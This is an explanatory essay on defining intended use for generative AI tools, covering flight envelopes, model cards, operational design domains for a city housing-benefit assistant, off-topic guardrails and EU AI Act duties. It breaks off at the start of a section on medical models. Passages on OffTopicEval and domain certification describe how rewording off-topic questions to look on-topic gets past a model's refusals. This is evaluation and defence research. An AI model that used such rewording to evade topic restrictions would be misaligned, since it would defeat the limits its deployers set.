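# Defining what a generative AI tool is for: intended uses, stated limits, response settings and user training

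## What a design envelope is and why generative AI tools rarely have a clear one

A product's design envelope is the set of users, tasks, inputs and conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. The phrase comes from engineering. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, requires the designer of a nuclear plant to establish a "plant design envelope" that covers every state the design takes into account: normal operation, faults that will probably occur during the plant's life, and a defined set of accidents that excludes some of the most severe.

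Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, images or code in response to a request, usually one in ordinary language. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on a large language model, a system that builds a reply piece by piece from patterns in a huge body of text. Makers of these tools seldom use the term "design envelope". They write about *intended use* (what the maker says the tool is for), *out-of-scope use* (a use the maker says it did not design or test the tool for) and limitations. EU law has its own term, "intended purpose". These terms sound like the engineer's vocabulary but mostly differ from it in substance, as a comparison with the airplane shows.

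### The flight envelope

An airplane's flight envelope can be drawn on a single chart, with speed on the horizontal axis, altitude on the vertical axis, and a closed line around the combinations at which the airplane can fly steadily and level. *Airplane Performance Envelopes*, a textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, explains what sets each edge. The left edge is the stall speed, below which the wings can no longer carry the airplane's weight. The right edge is the top speed, which depends on engine thrust or on the point where the airframe begins to shake or flutter. The top edge is the ceiling, where the airplane can barely climb, though cabin pressure and emergency-descent requirements may lower it for airliners.

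The left edge even has a formula:

$$V_{\text{stall}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\varrho}\cdot\frac{W}{S}\cdot\frac{1}{C_{L_{\max}}}}$$

Here $\varrho$ is the density of the air, $W$ the airplane's weight, $S$ the wing area, and $C_{L_{\max}}$ the highest lift coefficient the wing reaches before the airflow breaks away. A heavier airplane stalls at a higher speed, and so does one in thinner air. Calculation may not give $C_{L_{\max}}$ precisely, so engineers measure it in flight. During certification, they build the whole envelope from test points over many flights with several airplanes.

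The result then has to reach the pilot. The FAA's *Flight Manuals and Other Documents*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's handbook for pilots, describes how. Each airplane has an approved manual with a section called Limitations, which US rules require pilots to follow. The airspeed indicator shows the same speed limits in colour, with a green arc for normal speeds, a yellow arc for smooth air only, and a red line at the speed never to exceed. Pilots can also look up the stall speed for a particular situation. In the handbook's sample chart, an airplane weighing 2,170 pounds, banked at 20 degrees with its flaps at 40, stalls at an indicated 44 knots.

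Regulators also address which limits should be stated. Where a speed limit depends on weight, altitude or Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), Transport Canada requires a limit for each critical combination of these factors. The European regulator's guidance, in EASA's *CS 25.1501 General*, adds that the limits should be only those that the crew is competent to observe.

A machine-learning component can have a precise design envelope too, even though its behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) works through an example for takeoff. The component's operational design domain, a written list of the operating conditions in which an automated system should work properly, covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300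 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Heavy cargo planes can pass Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the makers must either exclude cargo planes or raise the limit, say to 0.5. If they have too little takeoff data from below sea level, they restrict the model to sea level and above. Each mistake in the envelope appears as a number that somebody can correct, because the component's inputs are measured on defined scales such as speed and altitude.

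### Why a chatbot has no such chart

A chatbot's inputs have no obvious axes, since the user can type anything. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, a paper from IBM, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) point out that users of these tools state what they want in open-ended language, whereas older software gave them fixed commands. The same input can also produce different outputs. Both facts make testing less informative. If an airplane flies safely at two nearby altitudes, an engineer has physical reasons to expect the same in between. If a chatbot answers two tax questions correctly, it is much less clear whether it will correctly answer a third, or the first one reworded.

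Some inputs plainly fall outside a tool's purpose. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the example of a cake recipe typed into a chatbot for internet connection problems. A maker who has settled on such a narrow purpose could try to have the tool refuse everything else. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested how well that works. It assigned each of 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a narrow job through standing instructions, then measured how often the model accepted questions within the job and refused questions outside it. According to the paper's subtitle, the models "Enter the Wrong Chat, Almost Always!" Describing a tool's job in its instructions is evidently a weak way to keep it to that job, though newer models may do better, and a maker can also put a separate filter in front of the model.

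A generative AI tool's reply may not warn the user that the tool is operating outside its design envelope. An airplane approaching a stall ideally shakes early enough for the pilot to react. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that language models present false or made-up statements (*hallucinations*) in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones.

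*Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023) listed question answering, programming, task automation, advertising copy and artwork among the uses of generative models. A single commercial chatbot may now cover most of that list. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such versatility can foster an illusion of universal competence, in which good performance on one kind of task hides weakness on another. IBM's catalogue of AI risks includes the failure to define a system's use, under the heading *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI*, because the relevant risks change with the use and a maker who has not specified it will struggle to identify them.

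Makers of generative AI tools rarely specify a clear design envelope, partly because they don't know everything their models can do. Designers of AI products are routinely advised to make clear what the system can do, but Weisz and colleagues note that this is hard when a model turns out to have abilities nobody anticipated. They advise makers to decide whether to show users the abilities that lie beyond the intended use or to restrict them. Restricting them makes a chatbot less useful, since a good part of its value lies in uses its makers never listed. A company that confined its chatbot to the tasks it had tested thoroughly might have very little left to sell, whereas an airline loses little by keeping its jets below their maximum altitude.

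### Where "intended use" and "out-of-scope" come from

AI makers now publish such limits under headings that go back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, who presented it at a conference in January 2019. They proposed that every released model come with a *model card*, a record of one or two pages. One of its nine sections, "Intended Use", covers the primary uses, the primary users and the out-of-scope uses. The out-of-scope entry took inspiration from warning labels on food and toys and from the datasheets that accompany electronic parts.

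"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives concrete examples of intended uses and limits. One is a warning against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is nearly as clear as a red line on a dial because the user can count the tokens. The paper's card for a smile detector recommends it for uses such as finding smiling photos and rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged only how faces looked. Its card for a program that scores how "toxic" a comment is recommends the program for helping human moderators and rules out fully automated moderation.

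Each of those programs does one thing. When a model is more general, the entries under the same headings are vaguer. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), a study of published documentation, found that developers called a use out of scope either because they had not designed the model for it or because they thought the stakes were too high. In some cards, developers state that they did not train the model to represent people or events truthfully, which puts any request for facts out of scope. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. That is sensible advice for a company's engineers, but it doesn't help someone with a question to type, and it would hardly meet the European requirement that the crew be competent to observe a limit.

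No one has to approve a model card the way the FAA approves a flight manual. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and they thought standards were unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has headings for intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses.

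### Honest overreach and deliberate abuse

That 2026 template asks for "potential misuse cases" under out-of-scope uses, which mixes honest overreach with deliberate abuse. A student who trusts a chatbot's invented reference is relying on the tool, in good faith, for something it cannot do reliably. A fraudster who has it write scam letters may be using it well within its abilities. The two problems need separating because better information might help the student but would not stop the fraudster. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* separates the two, with a tally of 87 for out-of-scope uses and 82 for malicious use and misuse. The focus here is honest overreach, with deliberate abuse included only where makers' documents treat the two together. Much of this overreach is *foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended use that the maker could have expected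 from ordinary human behaviour.

The word "misuse" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. Many AI companies use it to mean abuse. In research on automation, it has an older meaning, relying on a machine too much, while *disuse* means relying on it too little. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this older usage to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley.

### Relying too much and too little

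The usual terms for reliance today describe what a user does with a single output. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a correct one. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

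All of these are behaviours, so they differ from trust. Someone in a hurry may use an answer they don't much trust. One common cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it.

This simple table can make users' judgement look better than it is. If a model is right nine times in ten and a user accepts every answer without checking, nine-tenths of that user's decisions count as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, explains that a plain count of right and wrong acceptances cannot distinguish discernment from chance agreement between person and machine. About half the studies therefore use finer measures. The researchers record the person's own answer, show the AI's advice, and then record the final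 answer. This shows how often people give up a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. Chatbot replies are harder to classify because a long reply can be partly right, in which case it fits neither row of the table.

Whether to rely on an answer is also a separate question from whether the task falls within the tool's design envelope. A chatbot can be wrong about something within its intended use and right about something its maker ruled out, so users would still need to check some answers even if the intended use were clearly stated.

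It is hard to establish how much over-reliance happens in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, and counted a report only when all three agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The yearly number of these cases rose as AI spread, while they remained a sustained share of all reported incidents. This pattern is at least as consistent with wider use of AI as with users growing more careless.

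### What a maker can do about it

Aviation uses manuals, marked dials and flight training to influence how pilots fly. The maker of an AI tool has a counterpart to each. The one that takes the least effort is written information about the tool: statements of intended use, lists of limitations, and *disclaimers*, which are standing notices that the tool can be wrong or isn't meant for some purpose.

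Settings in the interface change the output directly, whether or not the user has read any guidance. Weisz and colleagues describe controls for the number of outputs and for "temperature", which makes a model's outputs more varied the higher it is set. A *verbosity setting* makes answers shorter or longer without changing the question. These controls are less exact than an airplane's. Weisz and colleagues also note that a request for a ten-word sentence can produce a much longer or shorter one, and that novices using a music tool dragged the temperature slider to its extremes to see what the AI would do.

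The remaining method is *AI literacy training*, which teaches users how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output. It requires the most effort from users, who have to spend time on the training and then remember it when they read a fluent answer.

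## An operational design domain for a language model

In March 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), from the security company Trail of Bits, proposed that AI systems of every kind should have an operational design domain (ODD), as self-driving cars already did. The paper was not posted to arXiv until June 2026. A car's ODD might list highways in clear weather. If the car drives safely there, its makers still know little about how it will perform on city streets or in snow, and the ODD makes that gap explicit.

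Carmakers have standard vocabularies for such lists, including ISO 34503, which *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites alongside an earlier British specification. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2025 German specification that defines the ODD for AI on the railways, and according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency extends the concept to any AI-based system. An ODD is harder to define for a language model, for the same reasons that a chatbot has no flight envelope.

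### Why risk depends on the application

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, and a *risk* combines the hazard's probability with its severity. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model without knowing what people will use it for. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives the example of software that recognises people in camera images. The same software could switch on a porch light or help run a driverless train. Failing to detect someone would only leave the porch unlit, but on the railway it could cause a death.

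An auditor who tries to assess the model itself therefore faces an endless list of applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly concludes that even well-executed evaluations of a model are not enough to mitigate the harms of AI in use.

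Tests of the model are still useful, at least for helping a developer choose a suitable one. The Fraunhofer white paper also says that trustworthiness can only be shown for a specific application, but it adds that a model's weaknesses carry over into the applications built on it.

Khlaaf also objects to calling an AI system safe because it does what its designers intended. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, but it could meet that requirement by cutting off another driver. The separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner beyond a set limit.

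### From conditions to hazards

Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories. "Application/Domain" covers fields such as law, health and government. "Users/Agents" includes the person typing, the people the output concerns and the staff who supervise the system. This category splits the vague phrase "human in the loop" into nine roles, such as correcting the system or being accountable for it. "Vector" is the part of the system through which harm can arise or spread, such as the training data or the interface. The other two categories are "Protected Characteristics", such as age, disability and language, and "Assets", such as money and data.

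To find hazards, a team picks one application and one level of the system, such as its overall design or source code. It then goes through the categories in combination and asks what could go wrong. The team records each hazard in a table, one row per hazard, with its source, trigger and likely effects. It grades severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

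One of Khlaaf's sample rows concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some groups. The trigger is someone using it on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missing a cancer. The grade is 2B, meaning critical and probable. The team would then add mitigations and regrade the hazard, repeating until the remaining risk is acceptable.

The frequency grade is the weak point. Khlaaf's proposal does not cover how to estimate likelihoods, which she calls an open problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A "B" may therefore be little more than a guess. The taxonomy also contains no limits comparable to a car's top speed. A team can use its categories to look for potential problems, but still has to write the operating conditions itself.

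### A worked example: questions about housing benefit

Suppose a city wants an assistant that answers residents' questions about its housing benefit. An invented but realistic ODD might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Adults asking about their own household; front-desk staff helping them | Landlords; lawyers preparing an appeal |
| **Tasks** | Explaining published rules, required documents, deadlines and how to report a change | Deciding a claim, predicting a payment, advising on eviction or other benefits |
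| **Inputs** | Typed questions of up to 200 words about this year's rules | Uploaded letters, photographs, questions about earlier years |
| **Languages** | English and Spanish, with separate tests for each | All other languages |
| **Stakes** | Mistakes the resident can still put right in time | A possible loss of the home; a deadline within seven days |
| **Human checks** | A caseworker decides every claim, and staff read 100 conversations a week | Any period in which staff have stopped doing this |
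| **Response** | An answer with a link to the rule | A plain statement that the assistant can't help, and an offer to pass the conversation to a caseworker |

If a tenant asks in English, "Which documents do I need to send with my application?", the question is inside the ODD on every row. The question "My landlord wants me out by Friday. Can he do that?" is outside it because of both the task and the stakes. The assistant should hand this question over even though the underlying model could produce a fluent answer.

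The table doesn't settle whether the assistant should answer "My son has moved back in. Do I have to report it, and will I lose the benefit?" The published rules cover the duty to report a change, but whether the family loses the benefit may depend on the son's income, and a caseworker has to decide that. The city could have the assistant answer the first half and pass the second to a caseworker, but it needs to write that rule down. If the family has only three days left to report the change, the whole question belongs with a caseworker, but the message doesn't show how much time is left.

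According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an ODD lets engineers work out what a system must sense to detect that it has left its operating conditions. A train has cameras for this, but the housing assistant would have to ask when the son moved in.

Deciding what a language model should do when a request falls outside its domain deserves as much care as deciding where the domain ends. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) describes a rule for automated customer service that New York City proposed in October 2026. Businesses would have to disclose such systems, offer customers a person to talk to and avoid sending them repeatedly to menus that don't answer their question. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) adds that businesses would have to transfer customers to a person quickly when a chatbot cannot fulfil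 a request. The rule is aimed at businesses, but it would be a reasonable standard for a city's own assistant.

Once the ODD is written, a team can look for hazards. Suppose the income limit rises in April but the assistant still uses last year's page. It tells eligible families that they earn too much, and some never apply. On Khlaaf's scale, a consequential error that affects many people is critical, and this one could recur whenever the rules change. The team might grade it 2B, then lower the grade to 2D after requiring staff to remove old pages on the day of a change.

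Language is another source of hazards. *OffTopicEval*, the benchmark of narrow assistants, also tested models in Chinese and Hindi. Google's Gemma-3 (27B) refused 94% of plainly off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese. Mistral (24B) accepted 73% of legitimate questions in English and 49% in Hindi. A model with the same instructions can therefore accept and refuse different questions in each language, so the city's ODD requires separate tests.

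The overall test score also depends on the mix of questions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% if the numbers are reversed, and 90.7% if they match the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany. If the city fills its test set with easy questions about documents, the overall score will hide poor answers about changes in the household. Each kind of question should appear in the test set about as often as residents ask it. The only addition I would make is separate tests for rare questions with serious consequences.

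### Holding the assistant to its domain

The city could instruct the model to stay on topic. In *OffTopicEval*, three of the larger models given such instructions failed to refuse an average of 12% of plainly off-topic English questions. Disguised questions were much harder. Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% after another model had reworded them to look on-topic.

Another option is a separate filter that judges whether a user's question fits the tool's instructions. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) trained a small classifier to do this in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. On about 17,000 test examples, it caught 99% of off-topic questions, and 99% of the questions it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o with instructions alone caught 97%, and 94% of the questions it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o also wrote the test examples, so real residents'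 questions could be messier.

Neither approach comes with a guarantee. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer one. They start from a set $\mathbb{F}$ of forbidden answers, which are off-topic answers that could do harm or that somebody might want to extract. Instructions for tax fraud belong in it, while "The sky is blue" repeated three times can stay out. A model $L$ has a *domain certificate* at level $\epsilon$ if

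$$L(y \mid x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \in \mathbb{F},$$

where $L(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model responds to $x$ with exactly the answer $y$. "Every prompt" includes attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Nobody can list all of $\mathbb{F}$, so Emde and colleagues check the certificate on a finite sample of off-topic answers. The limit $\epsilon$ also applies to each exact wording of an answer separately. They suggest $\epsilon \approx 10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. This is too optimistic if there are many forbidden answers. A million different wordings with a probability of $10^{-9}$ each would have a combined probability of one in a thousand, or about one forbidden response every two minutes at that request rate.

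Their algorithm, VALID, achieves the certificate by pairing the large model $L$ with a small guide model $G$, which has learned only from text within the domain:

1. $L$ proposes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. $G$ computes the probability $G(y)$ of the same answer without seeing the prompt.
3. VALID accepts the answer if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le k N_y$, where $N_y$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $k$ is a threshold that the deployer chooses.
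4. Otherwise $L$ proposes another answer, up to $T$ times in total. If VALID rejects them all, it returns "Abstained".

The combined system $M$ then satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{k N_y} \cdot T \cdot G(y).$$

The bound holds because VALID accepts an answer only if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN_y} G(y)$, and $T$ attempts can multiply that probability by at most $T$. The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the bound. To get a rejected answer accepted, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes $L$ *less* likely to propose it.

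Suppose two answers are each ten tokens long, and $L$ gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the on-topic answer and 0.01 in the off-topic one. The base-2 logarithms of the ratios of $L$'s probability to the guide's are 10 for the on-topic answer and about 33 for the off-topic one. With $k = 2$ the threshold is 20, so VALID accepts the on-topic answer and rejects the other. With $T = 1$, the bound for the off-topic answer is about $10^{-14}$.

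Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set $k$ so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples. With that $k$, 95% of the off-topic samples in each of the three domains had a bound below $10^{-10}$.

In the medical experiment, a certificate that covered the whole off-topic sample also made the system reject correct answers. The experiment used Llama-3-8B with a guide about a fortieth of its size. At $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ with a single attempt, VALID wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic answers. On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$, so the strictest setting lost about a third of the correct answers. With the housing assistant, each lost answer would mean a resident sent to a caseworker unnecessarily. More attempts per question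 would recover some of these answers, but would also loosen the bound and take more computing.

With a looser threshold, VALID rejected 99% of off-topic medical samples and only 1% of on-topic ones. The heavy losses come from requiring a tight guarantee, which a city worried about occasional stray questions may not need.

Because the guide is not given the question, it can also miss answers that are off-topic only in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, where VALID might accept "Once a year" as a reply to "How often should I shower?" because it is a fine reply to a question about filing taxes. They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. *C-SafeGen (2026)* instead bounds the risk as judged by a guardrail model, a classifier that sorts outputs by how risky they are, so its guarantee depends on how good that classifier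 is.

### Whether a general-purpose model has a domain at all

The main objection to this approach is that a general-purpose model has no domain to define. The Fraunhofer white paper concedes that systematically describing such a model's possible inputs is "practically impossible". Topics also have unclear boundaries, as the question about the son shows. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that "off-topic" means little when a tool's instructions amount to "Chat about anything".

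According to the white paper, a deployed application can have an operational design domain (ODD) even if the model can't. Its example is a language model that reads about a coin and works out which side is up. The ODD covers texts with at most two coin flips, a limit anyone can check by counting the flips.

Housing benefit has less clear boundaries than coin flips, but the reply still works. The city can treat doubtful questions as outside the ODD and accept that caseworkers will get more of them. The reply is much weaker for a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, because the deployed application is itself open-ended. Khlaaf would have the maker assess each intended use separately. That is feasible for the main uses, but people will keep asking for things that aren't on any of the lists. Keeping the lists current would also take work, since changing an ODD is slow and expensive even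 on the railways, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

### Wrong answers inside the domain

A tool can stay on topic and still be wrong. New York City's chatbot for business owners wrongly told The Markup (2024) that owners could take workers' tips and refuse cash. It also said that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances. Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that the city left the tool online, although the mayor acknowledged that its answers were "wrong in some areas".

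The chatbot was meant to answer these questions, so even a perfect topic filter would have let them through. VALID would probably have let the wrong answers through too. Emde and colleagues warn that a small guide model may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and "landlords may refuse vouchers" differs from the truth by one word. An ODD helps only indirectly. The city can use it to choose which questions to test, and can list wrong answers in the hazard table, but neither will catch a particular mistake when a resident reads it.

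Other methods check the content of an answer. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines (2026)* describes certificates that catch false statements when the evidence contradicts them, or when the model's answer changes from one attempt to the next. They miss a false statement if the model repeats it consistently and it agrees with a corrupted source. An outdated page on the city's website could cause the same problem, because the assistant would quote it faithfully.

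The city could avoid generated text for questions where a mistake would harm residents most. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* explains that older, rule-based chatbots give predictable answers and cannot make up information. Staff would have to write those answers and keep them up to date, and the chatbot would handle unusual wording less well.

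## What EU law requires makers and employers to say and teach

A city can choose whether to write an operational design domain for its housing assistant, but the European Union's AI Act requires a written statement of purpose for some systems. The Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few practices, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, and leaves most others with light duties or none. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, relaxing some duties and postponing others.

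Most of the duties fall on providers or deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system professionally. A hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot is a deployer, but a patient who uses the same chatbot at home isn't.

### How the maker's words fix the intended purpose

*Article 3*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the law, gives the amended definitions. A system's *intended purpose* is the use the provider intends for it, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as shown by the provider's instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is a use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

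Suppose a company sells a program for drafting job adverts and describes it that way in all its materials. If a recruiter pastes in CVs and asks the program to rank them, that is foreseeable misuse. But if the company's sales video shows someone ranking CVs with the program, the same request falls within the intended purpose.

Relying on the maker's words gives regulators something to assess before anyone has used the product. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an accuracy figure means little until the maker has named a use. The drawback is that the maker sets the standard by which regulators will judge it. Including sales material in the definition of intended purpose helps, because a company that wants to describe a narrow purpose to regulators usually wants to advertise a broader one to customers.

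The intended purpose also largely determines whether a system is high-risk. A system can fall into that category through a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a lift or medical device, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also do so if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. In an EU city, a housing assistant that only explained the rules would probably not be on the list, but one that assessed claims would be.

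### Instructions for high-risk systems

Deployers of a high-risk system must be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, so the provider has to supply instructions for use. Under the full text of the 2024 Act, published by the Council of the European Union, these instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the risks that could arise in normal use or foreseeable misuse, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must cover the system's performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs.

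The instructions for use are the closest thing in the Act to the Limitations section of a flight manual, because deployers have to follow them. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider has to design the system so that those people can stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name.

Article 9 requires providers to do more than issue warnings. They must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and add controls for the risks that remain. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

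The instructions are for deployers, so a private user isn't entitled to them. If a chatbot is not high-risk, its maker must still ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. But the Act doesn't require the maker to tell them which kinds of question the chatbot answers badly.

### What model makers owe to the firms that build on them

Many AI products run on a model that another company made. Under the Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other firms can build it into their own systems. Its maker must give those firms documentation with the contents listed in Annex XII, as the EU's workplace safety agency notes (EU-OSHA, 2024). These include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type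 and origin of the training data. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" as the Act defines it.

The documentation should give the firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the minimum list in Annex XII does not include error rates. A firm building a tool for tenants could receive every item listed and still not know how often the model gets tenancy law wrong, so it would have to test that itself.

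A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 includes a standard form for this documentation. The form marks which entries go to firms building on the model and which go only to regulators. Under "intended uses", a maker can describe either the uses it intends or those it restricts. An answer such as "translation, programming assistance and customer support" would be acceptable but far too broad to test against.

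Signing the Code does not prove compliance. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that companies are legally presumed to comply only if they follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### When a firm gives a system a new purpose

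If an employer sets a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose. If the chatbot was not already high-risk, this change makes it so, and the employer becomes its provider under Article 25. The employer then takes on a provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management.

The original maker stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. The European Union's amended Article 25 says this help can include handing over technical documentation, giving access for testing, and telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". The omnibus also made it possible to fine a maker for breaching this duty.

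However, the original maker owes none of this help under Article 25(2) if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exemption has a fair reason, which is that a company shouldn't have to support a use it has forbidden. But it gives an employer who ignores the prohibition the weakest claim to information about the failure modes, even though that employer probably needs it most. A clear prohibition doesn't remove model makers' separate duty to provide documentation under Annex XII.

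### The duty to teach

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk. It covers their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf, but not their customers. OpenAI, for example, has to take steps to help its employees understand ChatGPT, but Article 4 doesn't require it to do the same for users.

From February 2025, companies had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the omnibus replaced this duty on 27 July 2026, they must instead "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and where those staff will use the system. Under a new sentence, nobody has to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. The lawmakers explained in the preamble that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of company and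 particularly burdened smaller ones.

The change is smaller than it first looks, because the old duty required employers to do their best, not to guarantee a result. But the old wording named a sufficient level of AI literacy, against which an inspector could compare what employees knew. Under the new wording, an employer that offers a reasonable course has a good defence even if its staff keep pasting unchecked answers into their reports. The Act sets no number of training hours and requires no test. Its definition of AI literacy covers informed use and awareness of risks but doesn't mention the habit of checking outputs. The duty doesn't depend on whether courses change that habit, which is a question for the training studies.

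The Act itself sets no fine for breaching Article 4, so for most employers the penalty depends on national law. The omnibus, however, gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. The Office can fine these providers for breaches of "any applicable provision", which appears to cover Article 4. A firm that only uses ChatGPT stays under its national authority.

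### The position in December 2026

The omnibus left the duties for high-risk systems largely intact but moved their starting dates. The duties for the uses in Annex III were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and lawmakers postponed them less than a month beforehand.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| **AI literacy** | Providers and deployers to their staff | February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
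| **Model documentation** | Makers of general-purpose models to firms building on them | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| **Notice that a system is an AI** | Providers to the people who use it | 2 August 2026 |
| **Instructions for use, Annex III uses** | Providers to deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| **Instructions for use, regulated products** | Providers to deployers | 2 August 2028 |

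The duties that come with giving a system a new, high-risk purpose start on the same dates as the duty to supply instructions. As of December 2026, a company selling a recruitment system in the EU doesn't yet have to supply the instructions described in Article 13, but its customers already have to support their staff's AI literacy.

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

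A high-risk system put on the market before those dates comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Few makers of generative AI tools are likely to benefit from this exemption for long, because they replace their models so often.

### Medicine and the argument for walking backward

Medical devices are a good test case for this scheme because EU device law has long relied on a stated purpose. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt call that law's method "forward-walking". The manufacturer states what the device is for, estimates and reduces the risks of that use, and then monitors the device on the market, so a mistake in the stated purpose carries over into every later step.

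Their argument concerns specialised medical models, which companies make by training general language models further on medical data. They imagine one that reads chest X-rays and patient notes to help general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. Its maker intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, not for emergency care or for deciding on follow-up such as a CT scan.

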